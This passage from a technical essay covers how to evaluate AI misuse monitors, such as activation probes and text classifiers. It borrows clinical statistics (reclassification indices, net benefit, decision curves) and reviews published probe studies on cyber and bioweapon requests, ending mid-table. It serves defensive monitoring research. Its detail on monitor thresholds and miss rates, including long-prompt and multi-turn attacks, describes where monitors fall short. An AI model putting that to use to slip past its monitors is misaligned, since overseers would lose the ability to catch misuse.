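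The integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) takes the size of each change into account. Begin with the average predicted probability among harmful exchanges and subtract the average among harmless ones. Statisticians call this gap the discrimination slope, and the IDI is the new model's slope minus the old one's:

$$\text{IDI} = (\bar p_{\text{new, harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{new, harmless}}) - (\bar p_{\text{old, harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{old, harmless}})$$

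In the Framingham example, adding HDL to the model raised the average predicted risk for people who fell ill from 0.120 to 0.128 and hardly changed it for the others, so the IDI was 0.009.

### Significant results from useless markers

The strongest evidence against the NRI comes from simulations in which the true improvement is known to be zero. Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, used a dataset of 10,000 people, 10.2% of whom had the disease event, with four markers that had no predictive value. They repeatedly drew 420 people to fit the models and another 420 or 840 to test them. The improvement was significant by the likelihood-ratio test in about 5% of these trials, as expected. By the NRI, it was significant in 63.0% of the training sets and, depending on the set-up, in 18.8% to 34.4% of the test sets. Janes and colleagues want researchers to stop reporting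 p-values for the NRI.

The rate in the training sets is no great surprise, but fresh data should have cured the problem, and it didn't. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, show this with a simulated cohort of 10,000 people, fitting the models on 419 of them and testing on the other 9,581:

| Added to the baseline | Change in AUC | Category-free NRI | Two-category NRI |
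|---|---|---|---|
| One useful marker | +0.034 | 0.690 | 0.065 |
| Four noise markers | −0.012 | 0.129 | 0.023 |

Every number in the table has a p-value below 0.001. The noise markers made the predictions worse and lowered the AUC, but both versions of the NRI rose. When Pepe, Janes and colleagues repeated the exercise 100 times, the category-free NRI was significantly positive in 62 of the test sets and the two-category NRI in 82, but the AUC never rose significantly.

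A bigger test set won't help and will probably make matters worse, because if a useless marker's average NRI is above zero, more data only estimates that positive number more precisely. Better confidence intervals don't solve the problem either. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, find that the usual formulas for these intervals work only when the added marker is strong. They recommend bootstrapping, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the data. This gives a more reliable interval, but the estimate itself can still be biased.

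### How a worse model scores better

A good performance measure should be proper. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure as proper if its expected value is best when the model uses the correct probabilities. The measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities achieve that best value.

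The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if harmful, 0 if not), is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gets the best expected score. Suppose 20% of exchanges of some kind are harmful. A monitor that gives them all a probability of 0.2 has an expected score of $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. If it gives them all 0.1 or 0.3 instead, the expected score is 0.17, which is worse.

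Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, show that poorly calibrated models can score better than well-calibrated ones on both net reclassification improvement (NRI) and integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). In one of their simulations, even the model that generated the data, which is the best possible one, could be altered to score better without adding any new measurements.

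As an extreme example, suppose a text classifier gives only two scores. Its high-risk group contains 70 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones, so the true risk there is about 0.7%. Everything else goes into a low-risk group, where the risk is about 0.003%. The classifier reports both risks correctly. A developer then doubles the reported probability in the high-risk group and halves it in the low-risk group, without adding any information.

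Predictions rise for 70% of harmful exchanges and fall for 30%, which contributes +0.40. They rise for 1% of harmless exchanges and fall for 99%, which contributes +0.98. The category-free NRI is therefore 1.38, higher than the 1.27 for a good probe. The IDI is also positive, because the gap between the two groups' average predictions doubles. The AUC doesn't change, because the exchanges stay in the same order, and the Brier score gets worse. A 2015 blog post, *Net Reclassification Index: surprisingly weird*, uses an example like this and calls it silly. No one would make this change on purpose, but a model that has overfitted its training data makes a similar mistake, with predictions that are too high at the top and too low at the bottom.

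Van Calster and colleagues found the reverse case in real patients. They recalibrated an ovarian cancer model that had consistently underestimated risk in a new group of 894 women. All the strictly proper measures improved, but most of the improper measures that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy, got markedly worse even though the model was now better.

### The defenders' reply

Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) replied to Hilden and Gerds in *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. They argue that the measures are sound and that researchers have misused them. The 2008 paper already included advice to check calibration and to keep the AUC as the first criterion. According to Enserro and Miller's summary, Leening and colleagues also argue that Hilden and Gerds's example doesn't apply to models fitted in the normal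 way, because standard fitting methods automatically make a model's average prediction match the observed rate.

I don't think that rescues the measure.

 

The blog post explains that a useless marker can produce a positive NRI even when the average prediction is exactly right. Suppose the marker adds random noise to each exchange's log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When a probability is small, the noise in effect multiplies or divides it, and doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away, so the average prediction would rise. The fit compensates by lowering every prediction slightly, which leaves about 60% of low-probability exchanges lower than before and 40% higher. Around a probability of one half, the increases and decreases balance. Harmless exchanges mostly have low probabilities, so more of them go down than up. If the harmful ones sit near one half, the noise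 produces a category-free NRI of about +0.2.

A model could rule this out only if it were correct for every combination of its inputs, so that a useless marker got a weight of exactly zero. Van Calster and colleagues call that level of calibration practically unachievable. The noise-marker models of Pepe, Janes and colleagues also came from ordinary logistic regression, which is supposed to be safe.

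### How much of this applies to probes

None of these simulations involved activation probes, but a probe looks like the worst case. Pepe, Janes and colleagues say the problem is worse when training sets are small and researchers study several predictors at once. Their simulations added four noise markers, and in the simulations by Janes and colleagues, about 43 people in each training set had the event. A probe has thousands of inputs, and a developer may have only a few dozen real examples of harm. With more inputs than examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. If the developer then uses the same exchanges to combine the probe with the text classifier, the NRI will be enormous but meaningless.

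Freezing the probe first and fitting the combination on fresh data removes most of this danger. The probe then turns its thousands of inputs into a single score, so the regression estimates only one new weight. For a useless probe with standardised scores, that weight will typically differ from zero by about one over the square root of the number of harmful examples, or 0.15 with 43 examples and 0.03 with 1,000. By the same arithmetic as before, the category-free NRI would be about 0.06 or 0.01. Both are small, but with a million harmless exchanges in the test set, even the smaller one would make the harmless half of the NRI look highly significant.

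Poor calibration is harder to avoid. Developers often train probes on datasets in which half the examples are harmful, so the raw outputs are far too high for live traffic. A fixed probability cutoff then flags very different shares of traffic before and after the probe is added, and the two-category NRI may mostly reflect that difference. The text classifier from the previous section, with its AUC of 0.95, catches 50% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false positive rate. If the lab just lowers the threshold until 12% of harmless exchanges are flagged, recall rises to 88% and the NRI is 0.27. If the lab instead adds the uncorrelated probe and keeps the false positive rate at 1%, recall rises to 73%, which nearly halves the misses, but the NRI is lower, at 0.23.

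Matching the two systems' false positive rates avoids this. The formula's term for harmless examples is then zero, so the two-category NRI equals the gain in recall and can be reported under that name.

In *Net reclassification index at event rate*, Pencina, Steyerberg and D'Agostino (2016) propose another repair, setting the threshold at the event rate, the share of people who fall ill. The NRI then has a reasonable link to net benefit, a measure that weighs correct detections against false alarms, and is much harder to game. Van Calster and colleagues classify the Youden index (recall minus the false positive rate) as semi-proper at this threshold, meaning that a wrong model can tie with the true one but can't be expected to beat it.

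In cardiology, the event rate may be close to a threshold that doctors would use. For a monitor with a base rate of one in 10,000, using the event rate as the threshold means flagging every exchange with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful. For the text classifier in the example, this is the same loose threshold as before, with about 122,000 false alarms per million exchanges. That is a lot even for a monitor that only selects exchanges for a second monitor to check, and a lab couldn't block every exchange flagged at this threshold.

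### Keeping the table and dropping the sum

Kerr (2023), in *Net Reclassification Index Statistics Do Not Help Assess New Risk Models*, calls the family of measures "unhelpful (at best) and misleading (at worst)". Pepe (2011), in *Problems with risk reclassification methods for evaluating prediction models*, advises researchers to show the reclassification table and to report the NRI's two components rather than their sum. Leening and Pencina, on the other side of the debate, also ask for the components, so that readers can apply their own weights to misses and false alarms.

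For the monitoring example, that means reporting that recall rises from 60% to 70% and the false positive rate from 0.50% to 0.65%, preferably with the counts, because 0.15 percentage points sounds negligible but amounts to 1,500 more false alarms. The lab should also check how many harmful exchanges the text classifier would catch alone with a looser threshold. If its scores for harmful and benign exchanges are normally distributed with equal spread, it would catch about 64 harmful exchanges instead of 60 at a false positive rate of 0.65%, so about four of the ten extra catches don't need a probe.

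Cook recommends comparing predicted with observed risk inside each cell of the table to check whether the moves are accurate, which neither component reveals. Of the 2,015 newly flagged exchanges, 15 (0.74%) were harmful, compared with 5 (0.99%) of the 505 that the new system stopped flagging. The lab has apparently swapped a more dangerous group for a less dangerous one, which a well-fitted combination shouldn't do. With only five harmful exchanges among those dropped, this could easily be chance, so the lab should label more of the exchanges that changed status before acting on it. If the pattern holds, the lab could refit the combination, or keep all the text classifier's flags and only add the probe's. In this example, the second option would catch 15 more harmful exchanges than the text classifier alone and raise 2,000 more false alarms, or 133 false alarms per extra catch instead of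 150.

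## Net benefit: weighing catches against false alarms and cost

The probe in the last example raises 150 more false alarms for each extra harmful exchange it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and a lab has to quantify this before it can calculate net benefit.

Suppose that catching a harmful exchange does an amount of good $B$, and that flagging a harmless one does an amount of damage $C$. If an exchange has probability $p$ of being harmful, flagging it does more good than damage on average when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)C$. The lab is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

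$$w = \frac{C}{B} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A lab that would only just flag an exchange with a 1% chance of being harmful has a $w$ of 1/99, so it regards a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Call that number, $1/w$, the lab's exchange rate. For a monitor that flags $TP$ harmful and $FP$ harmless exchanges out of $n$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - w\,\frac{FP}{n}$$

Net benefit is measured in catches, so a monitor with a net benefit of 50 per million exchanges does as much good as one that catches 50 harmful exchanges per million and raises no false alarms.

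*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example with 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Doctors now biopsy all of them and find 25 aggressive cancers. A new marker would cut the biopsies to 72 but miss three of the cancers. If a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, finding it is worth nine unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 per 100 men, compared with 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 for following the marker, so using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone. A urologist who would do at most five biopsies per cancer should use the marker.

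The Brier score rewards accurate probabilities but doesn't account for this kind of judgment. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two tests for a dangerous but easily cured condition that 20% of patients have. One test catches 95% of cases but clears only half of healthy patients, while the other catches half of cases and clears 95% of healthy patients. Doctors would want the first, but the second has the better Brier score. The problem is much worse for monitors. The Brier score of a yes-or-no verdict is the share of verdicts that are wrong. The text classifier in the example gets 5,040 exchanges per million wrong, so it scores worse than a monitor that never flags anything, which gets only 100 per million wrong.

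### Decision curves

Few people can name an exact exchange rate between catches and false alarms, so Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed plotting net benefit as a curve over many values of $p$. Each value of $p$ sets both the weight on false alarms and the cutoff, so the model flags everyone whose predicted risk is at least $p$. The plot also has lines for treating everybody and treating nobody, since a model can be worse than either.

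The analyst still has to choose a range, but ruling out extremes is easier than finding the right value. Vickers and colleagues quote a urologist who would biopsy at a 10% risk and knows others who would at 6% or 7%. He or she thinks nobody should go below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. In the biopsy example, a statistical model beats the alternatives throughout the range from 5% to 20%, while the marker beats biopsying everyone only above about 11%.

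A monitor that flags nothing has a net benefit of zero. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, flagging everything has a positive net benefit only if a miss is worse than 9,999 false alarms. A lab that weighs misses this heavily should compare its monitors with withdrawing the model, which would also stop every harmful exchange along with all the harmless ones.

### The probe's gain at different exchange rates

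In the reclassification table, the text classifier alone caught 60 harmful exchanges per million with 5,000 false alarms, and adding the probe raised these to 70 and 6,500. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the probe raises net benefit from 55 to 63.5 catches per million. If a miss is only as bad as 99 false alarms, the probe lowers net benefit from 9.5 to 4.3. The probe breaks even when a miss is as bad as 150 false alarms.

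*Evaluating a New Marker for Risk Prediction Using the Test Tradeoff* (Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2012) expresses such a gain as its reciprocal, the test tradeoff. This is the number of people who must take the new test for each extra true positive, after allowing for false positives. Here it is 1,000,000/8.5, or about 118,000 exchanges per net catch. That would be far too many for an invasive medical test, but it may be reasonable for a probe, which adds only a little arithmetic to each exchange.

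These figures keep both systems at their existing thresholds, whereas on a decision curve the thresholds change with the exchange rate. The next table shows net catches per million with fixed thresholds and with adjusted ones. The last two columns assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier examples, and that the lab picks the best threshold for each system.

| A miss is as bad as | Text classifier, present threshold | With probe, present threshold | Text classifier, best threshold | With probe, best threshold |
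|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 false alarms | 9.5 | 4.3 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| 300 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| 10,000 | 59.5 | 69.4 | 84.3 | 86.7 |

At an exchange rate of 1,000, a lab could get 4.7 of the 8.5 extra net catches by loosening the text classifier's threshold. At 10,000, the text classifier alone, with a looser threshold, does much better than the present combination. At 99, the probe's harm disappears once the lab tightens both thresholds, because both systems had been flagging too much for a lab so averse to false alarms. The probe adds about seven net catches per million over a properly tuned text classifier at the top of the table, and between two and three at the bottom.

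The calculation can also find the exchange rate that a threshold implies. Under the same assumptions, the text classifier's current threshold is best if one miss is as bad as about 370 false alarms. A lab that chose this threshold by feel has been acting as if that were its exchange rate.

### The break-even price

To include running costs, the lab needs its values in money. If adding the probe brings $\Delta TP$ more catches and $\Delta FP$ more false alarms over $n$ exchanges, the most it should pay per exchange is

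$$\text{break-even price} = \frac{B\,\Delta TP - C\,\Delta FP}{n}$$

If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on every flag, each false alarm costs $5. If a catch is worth as much as avoiding 1,000 false alarms, it is worth $5,000. The ten extra catches are then worth $50,000 and the 1,500 false alarms cost $7,500, which leaves $42,500 per million exchanges, a break-even price of 4.25 cents per exchange. If a catch is worth only 200 false alarms, or $1,000, the break-even price drops to a quarter of a cent. If the lab first sets the text classifier to its best threshold, the break-even price with catches valued at $5,000 is under 3 cents.

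Vickers and colleagues account for the burden of running a test without using dollar values. They ask doctors the maximum number of times they would run a perfect test to find one case, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. A doctor who would order no more than 30 scans to find one cancer subtracts 1/30. In the monitoring example, a second language model that costs one cent per exchange would cost $5,000, the value of one catch, over 500,000 exchanges. That is two catches per million exchanges, which would reduce a gain of 8.5 to 6.5. A probe's computing cost should be far smaller, so whether it is worth adding will usually depend on its false alarms.

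The comparison should also include delay if users have to wait for the result. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports that a Mistral language model used as a guardrail took about 1.3 seconds per check, and 8.9 seconds in a version that reasoned first. Over a million exchanges, the difference adds up to roughly 2,100 hours of waiting, compared with 125 hours to review the probe's 1,500 extra false alarms.

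### The exchange rate in Google DeepMind's metric

Some institutions publish, at least indirectly, the exchange rate they use between missed cases and false alarms. NG12, a British guideline on suspected cancer, recommends investigating patients whose risk is at least 3%. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* interprets this threshold as the guideline group's judgment of the relative harms. On that interpretation, a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

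Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set their probes' thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the false positive rate on hard negatives, which are harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. The researchers say they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts but can accept an occasional false alarm on a hard negative.

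At first sight, these weights make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. But they apply to rates, and the two rates have very different denominators. Leave out the hard negatives and consider $n$ exchanges with a base rate of $\pi$. One more miss raises the miss rate by $1/(\pi n)$, and one more false alarm raises the false positive rate by $1/((1-\pi)n)$. The exchange rate is the ratio of their effects on the metric:

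$$\frac{1}{w} = \frac{5/(\pi n)}{50/((1-\pi)n)} = \frac{5}{50}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At a base rate of one in 10,000, this is 0.1 × 9,999, so a miss is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. (With equal weights the formula gives 9,999, the rate hidden in the NRI.)

Kramár and colleagues initially gave misses a weight of 1, which by the same formula is an exchange rate of 200. They raised the weight to 5 after finding the resulting miss rates extremely high. For the probe they selected for further study, misses on short attack prompts fell from 17% to 9%, while false alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, that is about 600 more false alarms per extra catch, which is worthwhile at an exchange rate of 1,000 but not at 200.

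The figure of 1,000 assumes one set of attacks and one set of ordinary traffic, which matches the paper's main list of the data used to set thresholds. But an appendix gives validation counts for five sets of attacks and two of ordinary traffic. If all seven entered the average, the weights would total 25 for attacks and 100 for ordinary traffic. The exchange rate would then be about 2,500, provided that the five kinds of attack were equally common and the two kinds of traffic were too.

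Hard negatives complicate the weighting further. Because the metric averages rates, a single error counts for more in a rarer kind of traffic. If hard negatives made up 1% of traffic, one false alarm on a security professional would count about four times as much as one on an ordinary user, even though hard negatives have a weight of only 2. The researchers seem to have wanted the opposite. A lab can avoid this by first deciding how much a false alarm on a single exchange should count relative to a catch, then deriving the weights from that.

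The base rate of one in 10,000 is also an assumption, so the weights give only a rough idea of the exchange rate between catches and false alarms at which Google's monitors run.

### When nobody knows the base rate

This last problem affects every net benefit calculation for a monitor, because most exchanges that no monitor flags go unread. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) avoids it by setting thresholds on harmless traffic alone, since the false positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but it doesn't show whether the flags are worth having.

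Written in terms of rates, the gain from a probe is

$$\Delta\,\text{net benefit} = \pi\,\Delta R - w(1-\pi)\,\Delta F$$

where $\Delta R$ and $\Delta F$ are the changes in recall and in the false positive rate. When harm is rare, a base rate ten times lower raises the break-even exchange rate about tenfold. The example probe needs a miss to be worse than 150 false alarms at one harmful exchange in 10,000, and worse than 1,500 at one in 100,000. A lab can't name the base rate exactly, but it can often say which of these is closer, especially if it labels a random sample as well as the flagged exchanges.

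A harder problem is that attackers respond to defences. Suppose the probe deters most attackers, and the base rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. At an exchange rate of 1,000, the probe's measured gain falls from 8.5 net catches per million to -0.5. If the lab then switches it off, the attackers may return. Net benefit doesn't include deterred attacks, so the lab should use the base rate it would expect without the probe. A shadow deployment, in which the monitor never acts and so can't deter attackers, gives some idea of that rate.

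### Unequal harms and different responses

The formula treats all harmful exchanges alike, though one might help a spammer and another might help someone who wants to culture a pathogen. In the example, the combined system caught 15 more harmful exchanges but stopped catching 5 others. If one of those 5 was as bad as 20 ordinary ones, the lab lost the equivalent of 24 catches to gain 15, and the probe made things worse even before counting false alarms. A lab can address this by giving each kind of harm its own exchange rate and calculating its net benefit separately. This needs more labelled data, and there may be hardly any real cases of the worst harms. The lab can at least read the exchanges that the new system would stop catching.

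Blocking and review also need separate thresholds and separate values of $w$, because a false alarm does different damage in each case. For this reason, *SkillGate* (2026), which describes a detector of malicious add-on files for coding agents, reports one false positive rate for all flags and another for flags severe enough to block a file. Neither rate is enough without the share of malicious files caught. A rival tool raised 11 false alarms on 1,500 harmless files, against 17 for SkillGate, but it caught only 18% of the malicious files.

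The false positive rate that reviewers can tolerate depends on how much they have to review. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, it ran at a false positive rate of 0.1% and produced 2.18 false alerts and 2.48 correct ones a day. A company that used only 584 packages wanted to catch more attacks, so it ran the detector at a 10% rate and got 1.24 false alerts a day. The researchers thought 3.5 a day would still be manageable.

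The response also affects $B$. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack and the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it's worth taking only for patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold is 5%. By the same logic, if half of blocked attackers rephrase and succeed, a catch is worth half as much, and the lab should accept only half as many false alarms per catch.

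Some alerts are not clearly catches or false alarms. In the company deployment that *ADR* (2026) describes, analysts judged 34% of the alerts about AI agents to be true and 49% to be false. The other 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. Whoever calculates the net benefit has to decide whether to count these as catches, false alarms or neither.

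### Costs that fall on users

If a lab sets $C$ by its own expenses, it counts reviewers' wages but not the afternoon that a wrongly blocked user loses, so an automatic refusal seems to cost almost nothing. False alarms also fall mostly on certain users. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, one detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless agent runs and 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. For a chatbot, the second group would include requests from security engineers and toxicologists, whose work is often the most valuable use of the model in that field.

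A natural way to weigh catches against false alarms is to ask the people affected, as medical researchers do. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* measured how many more false alarms people would accept from a bowel cancer scan that caught ten percentage points more cancers. In a pilot, participants accepted, on average, an increase in the false positive rate from 5% to 50%. A similar survey of chatbot users would be informative, but they would probably accept fewer false alarms. The scan might find a patient's own cancer, whereas an innocent user gains nothing personally when the monitor stops someone else.

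*DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, recommends repeating the calculation with several groups' values and reporting where the preferred test stays the same. A lab could do this with one exchange rate from its safety team and another from the people who handle users' complaints. These rates might well differ by a factor of ten and still lead to the same choice of monitor.

### Reporting a range

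A lab should fix the range of exchange rates before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that suits the probe. It can ask its staff, as the urologist was asked, for a number of false alarms per catch that would clearly be too many and one that would clearly be acceptable. It should then report the gain for each combination of exchange rate and plausible base rate. For the example probe, at its present thresholds, the gain in net catches per million exchanges is:

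| A miss is as bad as | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 85.0 | −5.0 | −14.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 99.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

A reader who disagrees with the lab's values can look up a different cell. If the net benefit has the same sign in every defensible cell, the disagreement about values doesn't need to be settled. In this table the sign varies, so the disagreement matters unless the lab can show that harm occurs in at least one exchange in 1,000. The lab should also publish the four counts behind the table (catches and false alarms, with and without the probe) and a second version of the table with each system at its best threshold.

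Statisticians disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Vickers and colleagues argue in their 2019 guide that a decision-maker should take the option with the best expected result, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus route that has been five minutes faster on average. But an interval can show whether to collect more data before deciding. The gain of 8.5 depends on 15 exchanges gained and 5 lost, and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 17. If the probe is cheap and easy to switch off, the lab can reasonably go ahead on the best estimate while it labels more exchanges. If the probe would block users, it's better to label more exchanges first.

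## Using a probe to save money

A probe that catches nothing new can still be worth having if it saves money, either by replacing a text classifier or by triaging inputs for it. In either role, it only has to match the classifier, so the lab needs to know how much money it would save and how much detection it might lose.

### Counting operations

Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token. A linear probe needs two operations for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model: 2 × 46 layers × 4,096 activations per layer, or about 377,000 operations per token. The 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 21,000 times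 as many.

McKenzie and colleagues estimate a millionfold saving. Their probe reads only one of the 80 layers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and is smaller than the text classifiers they compare it with.

| Probe | Operations per token | Text classifier | Operations per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers of Gemma 3 27B | 377,000 | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 21,000 |
| The same, with McKenzie and colleagues' dimensions | 667,000 | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 12,000 |
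| One layer of Llama 3.3 70B | 16,000 | 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 1 million |
| One layer of Llama 3.3 70B | 16,000 | 70 billion parameters | 140 billion | 8.5 million |

The second row differs from the first because the two papers give different sizes for Gemma 3 27B. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers with 5,376 activations each.

Which ratio is right makes little difference to a budget. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token. A 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads the same text adds 15% to that, and the all-layer probe adds about 0.001%. Replacing the classifier with the probe therefore saves about 15% of Gemma's own computation, and a probe that needed a hundred times less computation would save about the same amount.

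### The cheapest text classifier that does as well

The lab saves that 15% only if it needs a text classifier of that size to match the probe. If a much smaller one performed as well, the lab could switch to it and get most of the saving without a probe. The probe should therefore be compared with the cheapest text classifier that matches its performance.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, comes close to measuring how much money a probe can save. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained monitors to recognise prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Their text classifiers, in four sizes, cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the guarded model. They also tried two ways of re-using the guarded model's own computation. One was a linear probe. The other was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier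 and fed the output of the layers below.

Each monitor's score was its recall averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This avoids the main fault of ordinary AUC, which gives almost all its weight to false positive rates too high for any lab to use.

The best probes performed better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% classifier. A lab that replaced a text classifier of equal quality with such a probe would save between 2% and 9% of its serving costs, minus the cost of the probe. A simpler probe, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt, did worse than even the smallest text classifier. The retrained layer did about as well as the 25% classifier. Anthropic keeps the guarded model's architecture secret, so the paper gives only illustrative costs for these methods,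 0.1% for the cheapest probes and 4.25% for the retrained layer. On those figures, the retrained layer costs over 40 times as much to run as the cheapest probes, but it saves far more, about 21% of serving costs, because it can replace a more expensive classifier.

The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of re-use, because the small text classifiers might have improved with longer training, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Tillman and Mossing (2025) report similar evidence from OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. A much smaller text model, fine-tuned for content moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat the best of their probes on GPT-4o. They call this evidence anecdotal, but a lab should run that comparison before it builds a probe to save money.

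### Costs that the counts leave out

A text classifier's cost depends on how the lab runs it as well as on its size. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives a formula, which in simplified form is

$$\text{cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \times \text{tokens read} + \kappa_{\text{out}} \times N_s \times \text{tokens written}$$

where the two $\kappa$ are prices per token and $N_s$ is the number of answers that the monitor averages. A classifier that reasons before it answers writes many more tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads far more than one that reads each message once. In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, it reads 210 messages' worth of text instead of 20, unless the lab stores and re-uses the earlier computation. A wasteful set-up makes the probe's saving look larger than it needs to be.

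The counts include nothing for obtaining the activations that the probe reads. McKenzie and colleagues state this assumption, and they also leave out the cost of training. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, but serving software normally discards them almost at once, and copying them elsewhere is expensive. At two bytes per number, a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 16 kilobytes per token. All 80 layers produce 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. It is much better to run the probe inside the serving software and keep only its running score. Kramár and colleagues show that this works even for an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all tokens with weights that depend on the activations. For each set of weights, the software needs to store only the average so far and the logarithm of the total weight so far.

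Building a probe into a system that serves millions of users takes engineering work. Kramár and colleagues thank 14 people for helping to add probes to Google's production models. If the work costs $1 million and the probe saves one cent per exchange, the price assumed earlier for a second language model, the lab breaks even after 100 million exchanges. If the text classifier costs only a hundredth of a cent per exchange, the lab breaks even after 10 billion exchanges.

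Labels cost money too. A probe needs labelled examples, whereas a lab can prompt a language model to act as a classifier without any. Google had cybersecurity experts write and label many of its prompts. A lab that already trains its text classifier can re-use those labels. Computing power for training is a smaller expense. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on it for their whole project, including failed experiments. Very long prompts are an exception, because their activations don't fit in the training chips' memory. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on them, training cost 22 times as much.

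Some probes also need extra computation from the guarded model. Tillman and Mossing append a question to the conversation, such as whether it contains violence, and train the probe on the activations at the end. This worked better than an ordinary probe when there were few labelled examples. But they first reformat the conversation, so the model has to process all of it again, which costs about as much as asking the model directly. A lab that monitors ten kinds of harm can share that pass and add ten short ones if the question comes only at the end, but it needs ten full passes if the question also comes at the start. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid the second full pass by appending their question to the original prompt. They still put the cost at about 3% of the guarded model's, and the user waits longer for the first word of the answer. A text classifier of the same quality costs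 between 2% and 9%, so this probe might not save any money.

### Google's test on cyber misuse

The most detailed public test of replacement is a January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their monitors had to flag requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash's help with cyberattacks, but not the similar questions that security professionals ask. The text monitors were three Gemini models with a fixed prompt: the small 2.5 Flash Lite, the mid-sized 2.5 Flash and the large 2.5 Pro. The researchers tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both misses and false alarms.

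The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. They deliberately chose different test data, which included harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, attacks hidden in long prompts, conversations that turn malicious only after several messages, and jailbreaks. They also changed the ordinary traffic, setting thresholds on prompts unrelated to programming and then testing on programming prompts.

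All the probes read one layer halfway through the model, and they differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. The simplest averages a linear score over the prompt. The one that the researchers selected for further study first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, and then computes a value $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$ for token $j$. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens,

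$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

and uses the highest such average as the score. A short malicious passage can then stand out in a huge prompt, but a single odd token has less effect. The researchers also let AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, search through about 2,500 designs. Its final design did about as well as the selected one.

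They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on validation data. The weighting is the one described in the previous section. The prompted models give a yes or no, so they have no threshold to set. The main results on the test data, in per cent, were:

| Monitor | Weighted error | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: short security questions | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in long prompts | Missed: multi-turn attacks |
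|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
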